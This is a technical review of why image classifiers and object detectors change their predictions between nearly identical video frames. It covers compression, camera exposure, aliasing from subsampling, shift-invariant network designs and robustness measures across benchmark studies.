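Without human review, a test can include neighbouring frames that really differ and objects with missing labels, both of which make a classifier look less accurate on neighbouring frames. The lack of review in the earlier study by Gu and colleagues therefore can't explain its smaller loss. On reviewed frames, they would probably have measured a loss below 3%.

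Together, the two results also give a rough idea of how errors cluster. If the fine-tuned network is wrong on 3% of neighbours and those errors fall in 10% of the groups, an average failing group has about 30% of its frames wrong, or six out of 20. Independent errors at the same rate would have affected 46% of groups. A typical failing clip therefore probably has several wrong frames, which are harder to smooth away than a single one.

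### Visible differences between the frames

A large drop in accuracy could also come from flaws in the test. The most obvious possible flaw is that the frames differed in ways a person would notice, and the classifiers were reacting to those differences.

Shankar and colleagues tested how human review of the frames affected the measured drop in accuracy. They used a ResNet-152 fine-tuned on video frames, the best classifier in their 2019 collection. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, its accuracy fell by 16.2 percentage points on unreviewed frames and 14.4 on reviewed ones. On YTBB-Robust, it fell by 10.0 and 8.9 points, respectively.

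Those two reviewed figures are slightly wrong. The accuracies printed beside them, 84.8% and 70.2% for the first set and 92.9% and 84.7% for the second, give drops of 14.6 and 8.2 points, which match other tables in the same paper for this network. With the corrected drops, the effect of the review is still small, at 1.6 points on the first set and 1.8 on the second, compared with 1.8 and 1.1 as printed.

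The reviewers had removed about a fifth of the frame pairs, including those that differed most. This rules out obvious changes, such as a camera swinging away, as the main cause of the failures, because removing those pairs should then have reduced the accuracy drop by far more than it did. Subtler changes are harder to rule out, because a reviewer may accept a pair in which an animal's head has turned slightly.

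Across all the models and on both sets, frames near the edge of the ten-frame window also caused more errors than frames next to the anchor. The review reduced errors at every distance, most of all at the far end. This pattern is consistent with small changes building up from frame to frame until the classifier's answer changes. The furthest frames contribute more than their share of the failures, which is one reason not to treat the pm-10 drop as the risk of failure from one frame to the next.

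### Compression and the camera

Video compression stores frames in different ways. A typical file stores a few frames whole (i-frames) and others as changes from earlier frames (p-frames) or from both earlier and later ones (b-frames). The quality of neighbouring frames can therefore differ slightly, and a worst-case score might simply reflect errors on the most damaged frame.

To test this, Shankar and colleagues removed one type of frame at a time and scored the fine-tuned ResNet-152 again on ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

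| Frames used | Anchor accuracy | pm-10 accuracy | Drop | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 | 1,109 |
| Without i-frames | 84.7% | 70.3% | 14.4 | 1,104 |
| Without p-frames | 83.9% | 73.7% | 10.2 | 415 |
| Without b-frames | 85.4% | 73.2% | 12.2 | 699 |

They conclude that differences in frame quality are not a significant cause, which is a bit too strong. The i-frame row is almost no evidence either way, because only five anchors were i-frames. The other two rows leave almost only b-frames or almost only p-frames, and in both the drop is smaller than in the full set. Some of that difference could be chance, since with 415 anchors the usual formula for a proportion gives a 10.2-point drop an uncertainty of about 3 points either way.

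Smaller groups may also partly explain why the drop was smaller without p-frames. If p-frames were removed from among the neighbours as well as the anchors, as the description of the test implies, each remaining anchor had fewer neighbours, which shrinks the drop whatever the cause of the errors. Differences between frame types can't explain the whole drop, because at least 10 points remain without them, but they may cause some of the other 4. The test also didn't remove compression itself, since whole frames in these files are compressed too.

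As a second check on whether compression causes the accuracy loss, Shankar and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed photographs. Its accuracy dropped by 15.6 and 16.6 points on the two sets, slightly more than the ordinary ResNet-50's. This is weak evidence that compression isn't the cause, because training on JPEGs may not help with the different damage that video compression does.

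Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022) came closer to isolating compression in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*. They pointed a fixed camera at a motionless scene of model cars and people and counted how many objects the object detector YOLOv5 correctly found in each frame. The largest change between two consecutive frames was 17.4% of the objects present. It fell to 13.0% when they used uncompressed frames, and to 8.7% when they also replaced the fluorescent lighting, which flickers too fast for most people to notice, with a steady lamp.

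These percentages would fit a scene of 23 objects in which the largest change fell from four objects to three and then to two. Each percentage is a maximum set by a single pair of frames, so it doesn't measure how often such changes happen. But the experiment shows that a detector's output can fluctuate even when the scene is still, the frames are uncompressed and the light is steady. The output of a second detector, EfficientDet-v0, still changed by up to 13.0% under those conditions.

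Paul and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to the camera, which keeps adjusting its exposure time and signal amplification to make the video pleasant to watch. When they lowered the camera's maximum exposure time from a quarter of a second to 1/120 of a second, YOLOv5's largest change fell from 13.0% to 8.7%. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they couldn't see which exposure the camera had used for each frame, and the lower limit may also have changed the brightness and noise of the whole recording. Random sensor noise would also make frames differ even if every setting stayed fixed.

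### Frame rate, classes and labels

Shankar and colleagues checked whether a few slow videos, with large gaps between frames, caused much of the drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. They scored the fine-tuned ResNet-152 separately on the videos with 25, 29 and 30 frames per second, which make up 89% of the set. Accuracy fell by 14.0, 12.8 and 16.6 points, respectively.

The drop is about as large without the slow videos, so they aren't responsible for it. The 3.8-point difference in the drop between 29 and 30 frames per second is unlikely to come from the frame rate, since the two rates are almost the same. Each group has only 292 to 383 videos, so each drop is uncertain by 3 to 4 points either way. The videos may also differ in content, since the network is much less accurate on the anchors at 30 frames per second (78.3%) than at 29 (87.7%). The three rates are too close together to show how the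 drop would change at higher rates, such as 60 or 120 frames per second.

The failures on ImageNet-Vid-Robust are spread widely across classes. Lions and monkeys were particularly hard for the same ResNet-152, but its median accuracy drop over the 30 classes was 14.0 points, close to its drop over all the anchors. On YTBB-Robust the median drop across classes was 6.7 points, somewhat less than the overall figure, which suggests that the harder classes account for more of the loss there.

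Translating ImageNet's narrow labels into the videos' broad ones can be partly responsible when a classifier's answer changes between frames. Suppose a classifier gives "beagle" 30%, "basset hound" 30% and "fox" 35%. Its answer is "fox", even though dogs total 60%. A small change in the picture could move a few points from one breed to the other and flip the answer from "fox" to "dog".

To avoid translating narrow labels into broad ones, Shankar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet photographs sorted into the 30 video classes. It scored 61.0% on the anchors and 44.9% under pm-10, a drop of 16.1 points (the paper prints 15.1, apparently a subtraction error), compared with 15.0 for the ordinary ResNet-50. After fine-tuning on video, the 30-class network dropped by 17.9 points, compared with 15.1 for the ordinary one. The translation therefore can't be the main cause of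 the drop. The 30-class networks are also less accurate, which the team suspects is because networks learn less from coarse labels. With only one network of each kind, the slightly larger drops are not evidence that broad labels make flicker worse.

Accuracy also fell substantially on the shared set of hard frames, so many networks fail on the same frames. The drop in the score, which uses each network's own worst frame, therefore isn't made up entirely of errors peculiar to each network. The shared frames are still a worst-case choice, and an ordinary frame near the anchor is much easier, as Gu and colleagues' 3% loss indicates.

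### Object detectors

Shankar and colleagues tested three object detectors on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, using the version of pm-10 based on mean average precision (mAP). They scored each detector twice, first on boxes and labels together and then on boxes alone (localisation). All three had been trained on video frames, so unfamiliar footage is unlikely to explain their drops.

| Detector | Task | mAP on anchors | mAP on worst frames | Drop |
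|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Detection | 62.8 | 48.8 | 14.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Detection | 63.1 | 50.6 | 12.5 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | Detection | 79.4 | 63.7 | 15.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Localisation | 76.6 | 64.2 | 12.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Localisation | 77.8 | 66.3 | 11.5 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | Localisation | 80.9 | 70.3 | 10.6 |

The two Faster R-CNN detectors lose nearly as much on localisation, which ignores labels, as on detection, so the drop comes from misplaced boxes as well as wrong labels. In one example, the detector both mislabels an airplane and misplaces the box around it. Shankar and colleagues write that switching to localisation doesn't improve the drop, which is roughly true of Faster R-CNN but not of R-FCN, whose drop shrinks by a third. R-FCN ran on an older subset of the videos, so its scores aren't directly comparable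 with the others. Points of mAP also aren't comparable with points of classification accuracy, so a 14-point drop in each doesn't mean that detectors and classifiers are equally unstable.

Detectors also give inconsistent results on consecutive frames. Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, measured this on street and pedestrian videos in which every object has its own identity label. For each pair of adjacent frames, they calculated the share of objects present in both that the detector either found both times or missed both times. If ten people appear in both frames and the detector misses a different person in each, its accuracy is 90% on each frame but its consistency is 80%.

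Four widely used detectors, including Faster R-CNN, scored between 83.2% and 97.1%, depending on the detector and the video, meaning that they found between 3% and 17% of the objects in only one of the two frames. The more accurate detectors were also more consistent. Nobody checked by eye that the paired frames were similar. Detections counted only if the detector was at least 70% confident, so an object whose confidence score fell from 71% to 69% counted as lost. Some of the inconsistency may therefore reflect very small changes in these scores.

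Tung and colleagues also processed the images before detection, which raised consistency by up to 5.1%. One of the treatments that helped was lossy WebP compression. Paul and colleagues, by contrast, got steadier detections by removing compression. The two results may be compatible, because WebP compresses each image separately and can smooth away random noise, whereas video compression can add differences between neighbouring frames.

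## Why a tiny image change can alter the prediction

When a camera or an object moves slightly between two video frames, much of the picture stays the same but shifts by a pixel or two. This shift, called translation, is the best-studied cause of unstable predictions, partly because researchers can reproduce it with a single photograph and partly because convolutional networks were supposed to be immune to it.

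### Stride and subsampling

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each position in the image. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the feature map moves with it. Many networks, including ResNet-50, end by averaging each feature map over all its positions, a step called global average pooling. The average doesn't depend on where the responses are, so moving the image shouldn't change the prediction.

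This argument is incomplete because most networks skip positions. A layer with a stride of two computes its output only at every second pixel across and down. This subsampling saves a lot of computation because only a quarter of the values remain.

Azulay and Weiss illustrate the problem with a filter that detects one part of an object, such as an eye, and responds only when that part is exactly in the centre of its view. Without subsampling, moving the image moves the response but leaves the total unchanged. With a stride of two, the layer applies the filter only at even-numbered pixels, so it misses an eye centred on an odd-numbered one. Two pictures that look identical to a person can therefore give later layers different information.

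Strides in successive layers multiply, and in InceptionResNetV2, the network that gave unstable scores on the otter video, the combined subsampling factor is 60. Its output is certain to stay the same only if the image moves by a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of one in 3,600 possible shifts.

Subsampling can also help, according to *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Mouton, Myburgh and Davel, 2021), because it shrinks movement. After subsampling by four, a four-pixel shift becomes a one-pixel shift. If neighbouring values are similar, skipping some of them loses little information. Mouton and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and compared the networks' outputs before and after shifts of up to ten pixels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When each layer first pooled values over five-by-five-pixel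 windows, subsampling by eight raised the similarity from 0.62 to 0.79. With two-by-two windows, it lowered the similarity slightly, from 0.63 to 0.61.

### The sampling theorem

The sampling theorem, a basic result in signal processing, gives the condition under which skipping values loses no information. Any feature map can be written as a sum of slow and fast waves. The samples determine the whole map if there are at least two for each cycle of the fastest wave. With fewer, a fast wave produces the same samples as a slower one, and which slow wave appears depends on where the samples fall. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels sometimes seem to turn backwards in films.

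Azulay and Weiss use the term "shiftable" for a feature map that meets this condition. Let $r(x)$ be the filter's response at position $x$, and let $x_i$ be the positions that remain after subsampling. The map is shiftable if a fixed function $B$ can fill in all the skipped values from the remaining ones:

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i)$$

For such a map, global pooling gives the same result wherever the object is. The proof adds up the responses over all positions:

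$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i) \sum_x B(x - x_i) = K \sum_i r(x_i)$$

The inner sum is the same number $K$ for every sample, because shifting $B$ doesn't change its total. The sum over the samples is therefore a fixed fraction of the sum over all positions. Ignoring the edges, shifting the image doesn't change the full sum, so it doesn't change the sampled sum either.

The eye detector fails this condition because its response is a single sharp spike, which contains high spatial frequencies. A detector whose response fades gradually over several pixels can meet it. Each sample still changes when the eye moves, but the increases and decreases cancel out.

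The proof also holds when different regions of the image move by different amounts, as long as each detector responds to only one region. This describes a walking animal better than a shift of the whole picture does, but the proof still assumes that nothing becomes hidden or comes into view.

### One-pixel experiments

To find out how often a one-pixel change alters the prediction, Azulay and Weiss tested six ready-trained networks on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. They made each pair of nearly identical images in one of four ways:

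- They cut a random square out of the photograph, enlarged or shrank it to the network's input size, and then moved the square one pixel diagonally.
- They shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the background with colours blended from the photograph.
- They left the small photograph in place on the black background and made it one pixel larger.

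The top-1 prediction changed in about 5% to nearly 30% of pairs, depending on the network and the method. The table gives results for five of the networks, which came from the software libraries Keras and PyTorch.

| Network | Library | Moved crop | Moved on black background |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
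| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

The first method better reflects how the networks handle ordinary photographs, since they had trained on crops like these and not on small pictures surrounded by black. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same basic design, but one fails more than twice as often as the other on moved crops, so subsampling can't be the only cause. These failure rates are averages. Azulay and Weiss did not search for the shift that would most disrupt the prediction for each picture.

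The researchers also trained classifiers on the output of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed the prediction less than 5% of the time for classifiers trained on early layers, and more often for those trained on deeper layers. This is consistent with the subsampling explanation, but deeper layers also come after more nonlinear steps, which also affect sensitivity to shifts.

### Why training on shifted images is not enough

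Networks usually train on random crops, which show the same object in many positions, so they could learn to ignore small shifts. Azulay and Weiss argue that they do learn this, but only for pictures similar to the training photographs. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. For example, nearly all of ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the dog's face. A network can fit these pictures perfectly and still change its prediction when a small terrier in the corner of a frame shifts slightly.

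The main evidence comes from measuring how typical each test image is, based on its similarity to its ten closest training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the prediction for the most typical images, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even with the ordinary crop method.

*Generalization to translation shifts* (Gunasekar, 2022) objects that padding and resizing the test images makes them differ from the training images in more than position. This is a fair criticism of the results on black backgrounds, but it doesn't affect the typicality result, which used ordinary crops. A bigger weakness of the typicality result is that unusual pictures are probably harder to classify in general, so it doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of difficulty.

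Gunasekar's own experiments are more favourable to augmentation. She padded small photographs the same way for training and testing, trained several kinds of network with random crops of at most four pixels, and tested them on larger shifts. Even this slight augmentation reduced the loss of accuracy in every kind of network, and crops of one or two pixels were sometimes enough. Azulay and Weiss, however, found on CIFAR-10 that augmentation helped mainly within the range of changes used in training. The two results are easier to reconcile because Gunasekar measured average accuracy on shifted images, which can stay level while some predictions become correct and others become wrong.

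### Blurring before subsampling

If fast waves in the feature map cause the changed prediction, the standard remedy is to blur the map before skipping values. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) showed how to add this step to existing designs, including those that use max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window.

Max-pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 with a window and stride of two gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one place, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, so the average doubles from 0.5 to 1. Zhang's version takes the maximum at every position and blurs the result before skipping every second value. This gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it, so the average is 0.75 in both cases.

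On ImageNet, the improvement was modest. Zhang measured how often a network gave the same answer for two randomly shifted crops of a photograph. For ResNet-50, the strongest blur raised this consistency from 89.2% to 91.3%, removing about a fifth of the disagreements. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, which was surprising because blurring discards detail.

Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks with their own methods and found that a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of predictions for small pictures on a background. They blame the nonlinear steps between layers, such as the commonly used ReLU, which replaces values below a threshold with zero. In their example, the signals (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0) come from blurring and subsampling the same input at positions one pixel apart. Both add up to 8. Replacing every value below 5 with zero changes the totals to 0 and 6, even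 though the blurring worked as intended.

### Networks without aliasing

Dropping subsampling altogether solves the problem. Azulay and Weiss did this on CIFAR-10 and got a network that was perfectly stable under translation and about as accurate as the ordinary version, but the method takes too much computation for larger images.

Another approach, which needs less computation, is to choose which positions to keep based on the image. A stride of two allows four grids, because the rows and columns can each start on an odd or an even pixel. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, keep the grid with the strongest responses. When the image moves by one pixel, the strongest responses move to another grid, and the network selects that grid instead. The prediction therefore doesn't change under whole-pixel shifts, but a moving camera rarely shifts a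 picture by a whole number of pixels.

*Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) also changes the nonlinear steps to handle shifts of a fraction of a pixel. ReLU can create arbitrarily high frequencies, so no finite number of samples is always enough to capture its output. Squaring a signal only doubles its highest frequency, so the paper's network, AFC, uses quadratic functions instead. It interpolates extra samples to make room for the higher frequencies, applies the function, filters out frequencies too high for the original grid, and then returns to that grid.

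AFC's prediction stayed the same in every test with whole-pixel and half-pixel shifts. For ConvNeXt, the ordinary version of the same network, the prediction stayed the same in 94.8% of whole-pixel tests and 92.0% of half-pixel tests. AFC was 1.1 points less accurate than ConvNeXt (81.0% against 82.1%) and took about five times as long to train.

Vision transformers need different fixes because a small shift changes the contents of every image patch, and many of these networks also label each patch with its absolute position. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) describes a transformer that avoids most of these effects. Its prediction stayed the same after about 99% of shifts with almost no loss of accuracy, but training took seven times as long.

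Researchers are still proposing fixes, including another convolutional network design in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026). *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that global average pooling makes VGG networks much more stable but leaves a repeating pattern of errors. Accuracy recovers when the shift is a multiple of the pooling window, as the subsampling explanation predicts.

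### Real camera motion

The guarantees of complete stability apply only to wrap-around shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture reappear on the other. The mathematics needs this because the shifted image must contain exactly the same values as the original. When a real camera turns, one strip of the scene leaves the picture and a new strip enters on the other side. The new pixels can change the feature maps near the edge, and therefore the average over all positions. No design can guarantee the same answer for every such shift, since the object itself may leave the frame. (Wrap-around shifts do occur in 360-degree panoramas, and they match real movement when an object is on a plain background.)

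Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the crop that the network sees in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, so new pixels came in at the edge but the main object stayed fully visible. For each model, they counted the photographs whose predicted label stayed the same under every shift up to a given size. This is a worst-case score like pm-k accuracy, but it measures whether the label changed, not whether it was correct.

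The models included DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion images paired with text.

| Model | Label unchanged, shifts up to 1 pixel | Label unchanged, shifts up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 69.8% |
| OpenCLIP | 85.4% | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 | 93.5% | 84.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 94.4% | 85.7% |
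| AFC | 97.3% | 87.7% |

AFC's score was no longer perfect but was still the highest, so removing aliasing helps even where the guarantee doesn't apply. Huge training sets did not remove the problem. DINOv2 was no more stable than ConvNeXt-L, which was trained on ImageNet in the usual way, though their scores are too close to rank the two models using only 1,000 images. OpenCLIP's low score may partly reflect how it was tested, since it had no trained classifier and took its labels from the most similar known images.

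Shifman and Weiss tested how a one-pixel shift affects an image's representation, the list of numbers that a network computes before choosing a label. They used the representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. Some one-pixel shift changed which picture came first for 38% of images with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP. These percentages are not rates of wrong labels. Many of the 1,300 pictures may be almost equally similar to the image, so a small change can reorder them without affecting the label.

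### Choosing the same crop

Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. Their method gives every possible crop of the image a score that depends only on the crop's pixels, then passes the highest-scoring crop to the network. When the camera turns slightly, most crops are still in the picture, slightly shifted, with the same scores. The same crop therefore usually scores highest, and the network receives exactly the same pixels.

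The score doesn't need to find the object. One version multiplies the pixels by fixed random numbers and scrambles the result, so the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere. This makes it possible to calculate a minimum level of stability. A 224-pixel image has 85 positions for a 140-pixel crop in each direction. The original image and its one-pixel shifts contain $87 \times 87$ different crops between them, of which $83 \times 83$ appear in all of them. The chance that the winner is one of the shared crops is

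$$\left(\frac{83}{87}\right)^2 \approx 0.91$$

DINOv2 exceeded this guaranteed minimum, keeping its label on 98.7% of images, because a different crop often gets the same label. Its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%, while ConvNeXt-L's fell by about five percentage points. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the guaranteed minimum falls to 42%, but DINOv2 still kept its label on about 90% of images.

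The method handles only whole-pixel shifts, and it would probably work less well on video than on shifted photographs. Sensor noise and compression change pixel values throughout a frame, so the same crop could get a different score in the next frame. The random version seems especially vulnerable because it scrambles the scores by design.

### Uncertain predictions

When two classes have nearly equal scores, the image is near the decision boundary between them. There is some evidence that unstable predictions are more common for such images. Azulay and Weiss found that one-pixel shifts changed the prediction more often when the network was less confident, although typicality was a better predictor of these changes.

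Vision-language models follow a similar pattern. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked models questions about photographs, then repeated the questions after small changes to the image. The stability of an answer correlated strongly with the model's confidence (0.76, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They also tested two leading models of the time with eight sideways wrap-around shifts of at most 16 pixels. At least one shift changed the answer for 19% of images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

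Near-ties can't explain every changed prediction. In one example, a two-pixel shift changed a model's answer about two butterflies from "yes" to "no", with a large jump in probability rather than a slight move past 50%. In Azulay and Weiss's crop test, a one-pixel shift changed the top class's score by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the network. Low confidence may also be a symptom as well as a cause, since an unfamiliar picture can both lower a network's confidence and make it sensitive to shifts.

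### From shifts to video

Translation is only one of the changes between video frames. Paul and colleagues' detectors gave varying results on a motionless scene filmed with a fixed camera, where translation can't have been the cause. Zhang's results on ImageNet-P, a set of artificial sequences built from photographs, also cover changes other than translation. The table shows how often ResNet-50's prediction changed, with and without the strongest blur.

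| Change | Ordinary ResNet-50 | With blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Rotation | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| Scale | 11.3% | 9.5% |
| Motion blur | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Brightness | 3.0% | 3.2% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the test's designers chose the size of each change. Still, blurring helped most with translation, less with motion blur and noise, and not at all with brightness. A network's predictions could therefore become perfectly stable under shifts and still change with brightness. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that six large models from OpenAI and Meta were generally not robust to ordinary edits such as JPEG compression and changes in brightness or contrast.

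These changes can also make small shifts in position more harmful. When Michaeli and colleagues added noise, blur and similar damage to the test images, networks without the alias-free design lost more of their accuracy to shifts of a fraction of a pixel. The loss grew from 5% to as much as 23% as the damage got worse. Video frames are often blurred or compressed, and they show objects off-centre or from odd angles, so learned stability may well be weakest on them.

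Changes in pose are the hardest to connect to this research. When an animal turns its head, some parts disappear and others come into view, so new pixels appear in the middle of the object rather than at the edge of the frame, as they do when a camera turns. The otter video is an example, but we can't tell from one selected clip whether aliasing caused the prediction to change.

The shift effect is large enough to be a plausible cause of flicker. For 30% of photographs, at least one shift of up to nine pixels changed ResNet-50's label. On video, the same architecture misclassified at least one similar frame for about 22% of the anchor frames it classified correctly. These similar figures don't show that the failures have the same cause, because the first covers any label change among 1,000 narrow classes over hundreds of possible shifts, while the second covers errors among 30 broad classes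 over at most 20 frames. A stronger test would compare networks with and without these repairs on human-checked video frames, accounting for any difference in their ordinary accuracy.

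## Whether robustness methods beat the accuracy trend

Taori and colleagues made such a comparison in 2020, running 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, including both human-checked video sets, and collecting about a billion predictions.

Their collection has 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000-class training set without special measures for robustness. Another 86 models use a method meant to increase robustness, and 30 were trained on much more data. These counts add up to 194, ten short of the total. The 86 include 27 of Zhang's blurred networks, with nine designs at three strengths of blur each. Others in this group were trained on rotated, noisy or compressed photographs, on photographs repainted in artistic styles, or on adversarial examples.

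### Effective and relative robustness

In the earlier example, one model falls from 80% to 75% accuracy when the test pictures change, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The first falls less, but ordinary models of different accuracy may also fall by different amounts. If ordinary models with 80% accuracy typically score 70% on the changed pictures, and those with 90% typically score 80%, then the first model does 5 points better than expected and the second does 4 points worse.

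This difference from the expected score is effective robustness. Write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for the accuracy of model $f$ on the ordinary test pictures, $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on the changed ones, and $\beta(x)$ for the score that the accuracy trend predicts for an ordinary model with accuracy $x$. Then

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Taori and colleagues find $\beta$ by fitting a straight line to the standard models only. They first convert each accuracy into log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of being right, because a line fits the converted points best. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% counts as more progress than going from 50% to 55%, since the odds rise from 9 to 19 in the first case and only from 1 to 1.2 in the second. With $a$ and $b$ as the fitted constants, the trend is

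$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a + b\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

A model can have positive effective robustness and still be a bad choice. If a training method makes a model worse on ordinary pictures, the trend predicts a lower score on the changed ones too, and that lower score is easier to beat. Relative robustness therefore compares the model trained with the method, $f'$, with the same base model trained without it, $f$:

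$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

A useful method should score above zero on both measures. Putting the first definition into the second shows how they are connected:

$$\tau(f') = \rho(f') - \rho(f) - \Big[\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f')\big)\Big]$$

The term in brackets is how far the expected score falls because the method made the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. The method raises accuracy on the changed pictures only if its gain in effective robustness is larger than this drop.

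### Two shifts in the same videos

Taori and colleagues use the video sets for two easily confused tests. The first compares a model's accuracy on ImageNet photographs with its accuracy on anchor frames of the same classes, which measures how well it copes with video footage in general. The second, the consistency shift, compares accuracy on anchor frames with accuracy on each model's worst neighbour frame, and is the only one of the two that measures flicker.

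Several kinds of data augmentation beat the trend between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust. The table gives the results for versions of ResNet-50, in percentage points.

| Pictures used in training | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Pixelated | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| JPEG-compressed | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Gaussian noise, contrast changes, motion blur and JPEG | 4.8 | 5.0 |
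| Gaussian noise | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The greyscale network looks best on effective robustness mostly because its low ImageNet accuracy (63.3%, against 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50) lowers the accuracy the trend predicts for it. The JPEG network kept most of its ImageNet accuracy (73.6%) and made a real gain on the anchors. These gains did not carry over consistently to the other natural shifts in the study. The trend is also looser on YTBB-Robust, where ImageNet accuracy explains 83% of the variation between standard models, compared with 95% on the anchors of ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Taori and colleagues suspect that YTBB-Robust's classes match ImageNet's poorly.

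A network can be more accurate on anchors and still flicker more. In the 2019 results of Shankar and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed photographs beats the ordinary one by 5.3 points on the anchors of YTBB-Robust, but by only 1.9 points on the worst frames. Its accuracy therefore drops more between the two, by 16.6 points instead of 13.2. The JPEG network is still the better choice for classifying such footage, since it is more accurate on both the anchors and the worst frames.

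### Results on neighbour frames

On the consistency shift, most robustness methods left models close to the trend. The two exceptions Taori and colleagues name are adversarially trained models and one very large model also trained on 300 million extra images. Zhang's networks, which blur before subsampling, are not among them, so any benefit from blurring was too small to stand out. This fits blurring's modest effect on shifted photographs. The convolutional networks that guarantee stability under fractional shifts came later and are not in the collection.

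Adversarial training adds a search to each step of ordinary training. For a picture $x$ with label $y$, the program looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the network's error $L$ the most without altering any pixel by more than a limit $\varepsilon$. It then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the altered picture. Over the whole training set, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

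The symbol $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value. Some versions instead limit the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

The adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points above the trend on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points above it on YTBB-Robust. But they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that they rarely did better on the worst frames than ordinary models. The adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust, meaning that their accuracy on the worst frames was lower than an ordinary ResNet-50's by those amounts. Some of them did better than the ordinary ResNet-50 on YTBB-Robust.

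The 6.7 and the −8.5 can't be combined because they describe different groups of models. For the ResNet-50 versions alone, average effective robustness was 4.3 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 3.9 on YTBB-Robust. If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies on the trend, the equation linking the two measures implies that lower accuracy accounts for a loss of 12.8 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust (4.3 plus 8.5) and 4.6 points on YTBB-Robust (3.9 plus 0.7). Adversarial training offset about a third of that loss on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and most of it on YTBB-Robust.

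The accuracy loss depends heavily on how large a change the training allows. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy falls from 76.1% to 62.4% when the limit is 4 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and to 47.9% when the limit is 8. The loss is probably smaller on YTBB-Robust because some of these networks also beat the trend that predicts anchor-frame accuracy from ImageNet accuracy. Taori and colleagues list three that did so by 5.0 to 6.4 points, which narrowed their gap to the ordinary network on the anchor frames alone.

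### A rough trend line from two networks

The accuracies that Shankar and colleagues published in 2019 allow a rough version of this calculation. Their one adversarially trained network is a ResNeXt-101, a variant of the ResNet design. At the time, it performed best against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. It scores 54.3% on the anchors of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 40.8% under pm-10, a drop of 13.5 points, although one table in the paper lists the drop as 12.4.

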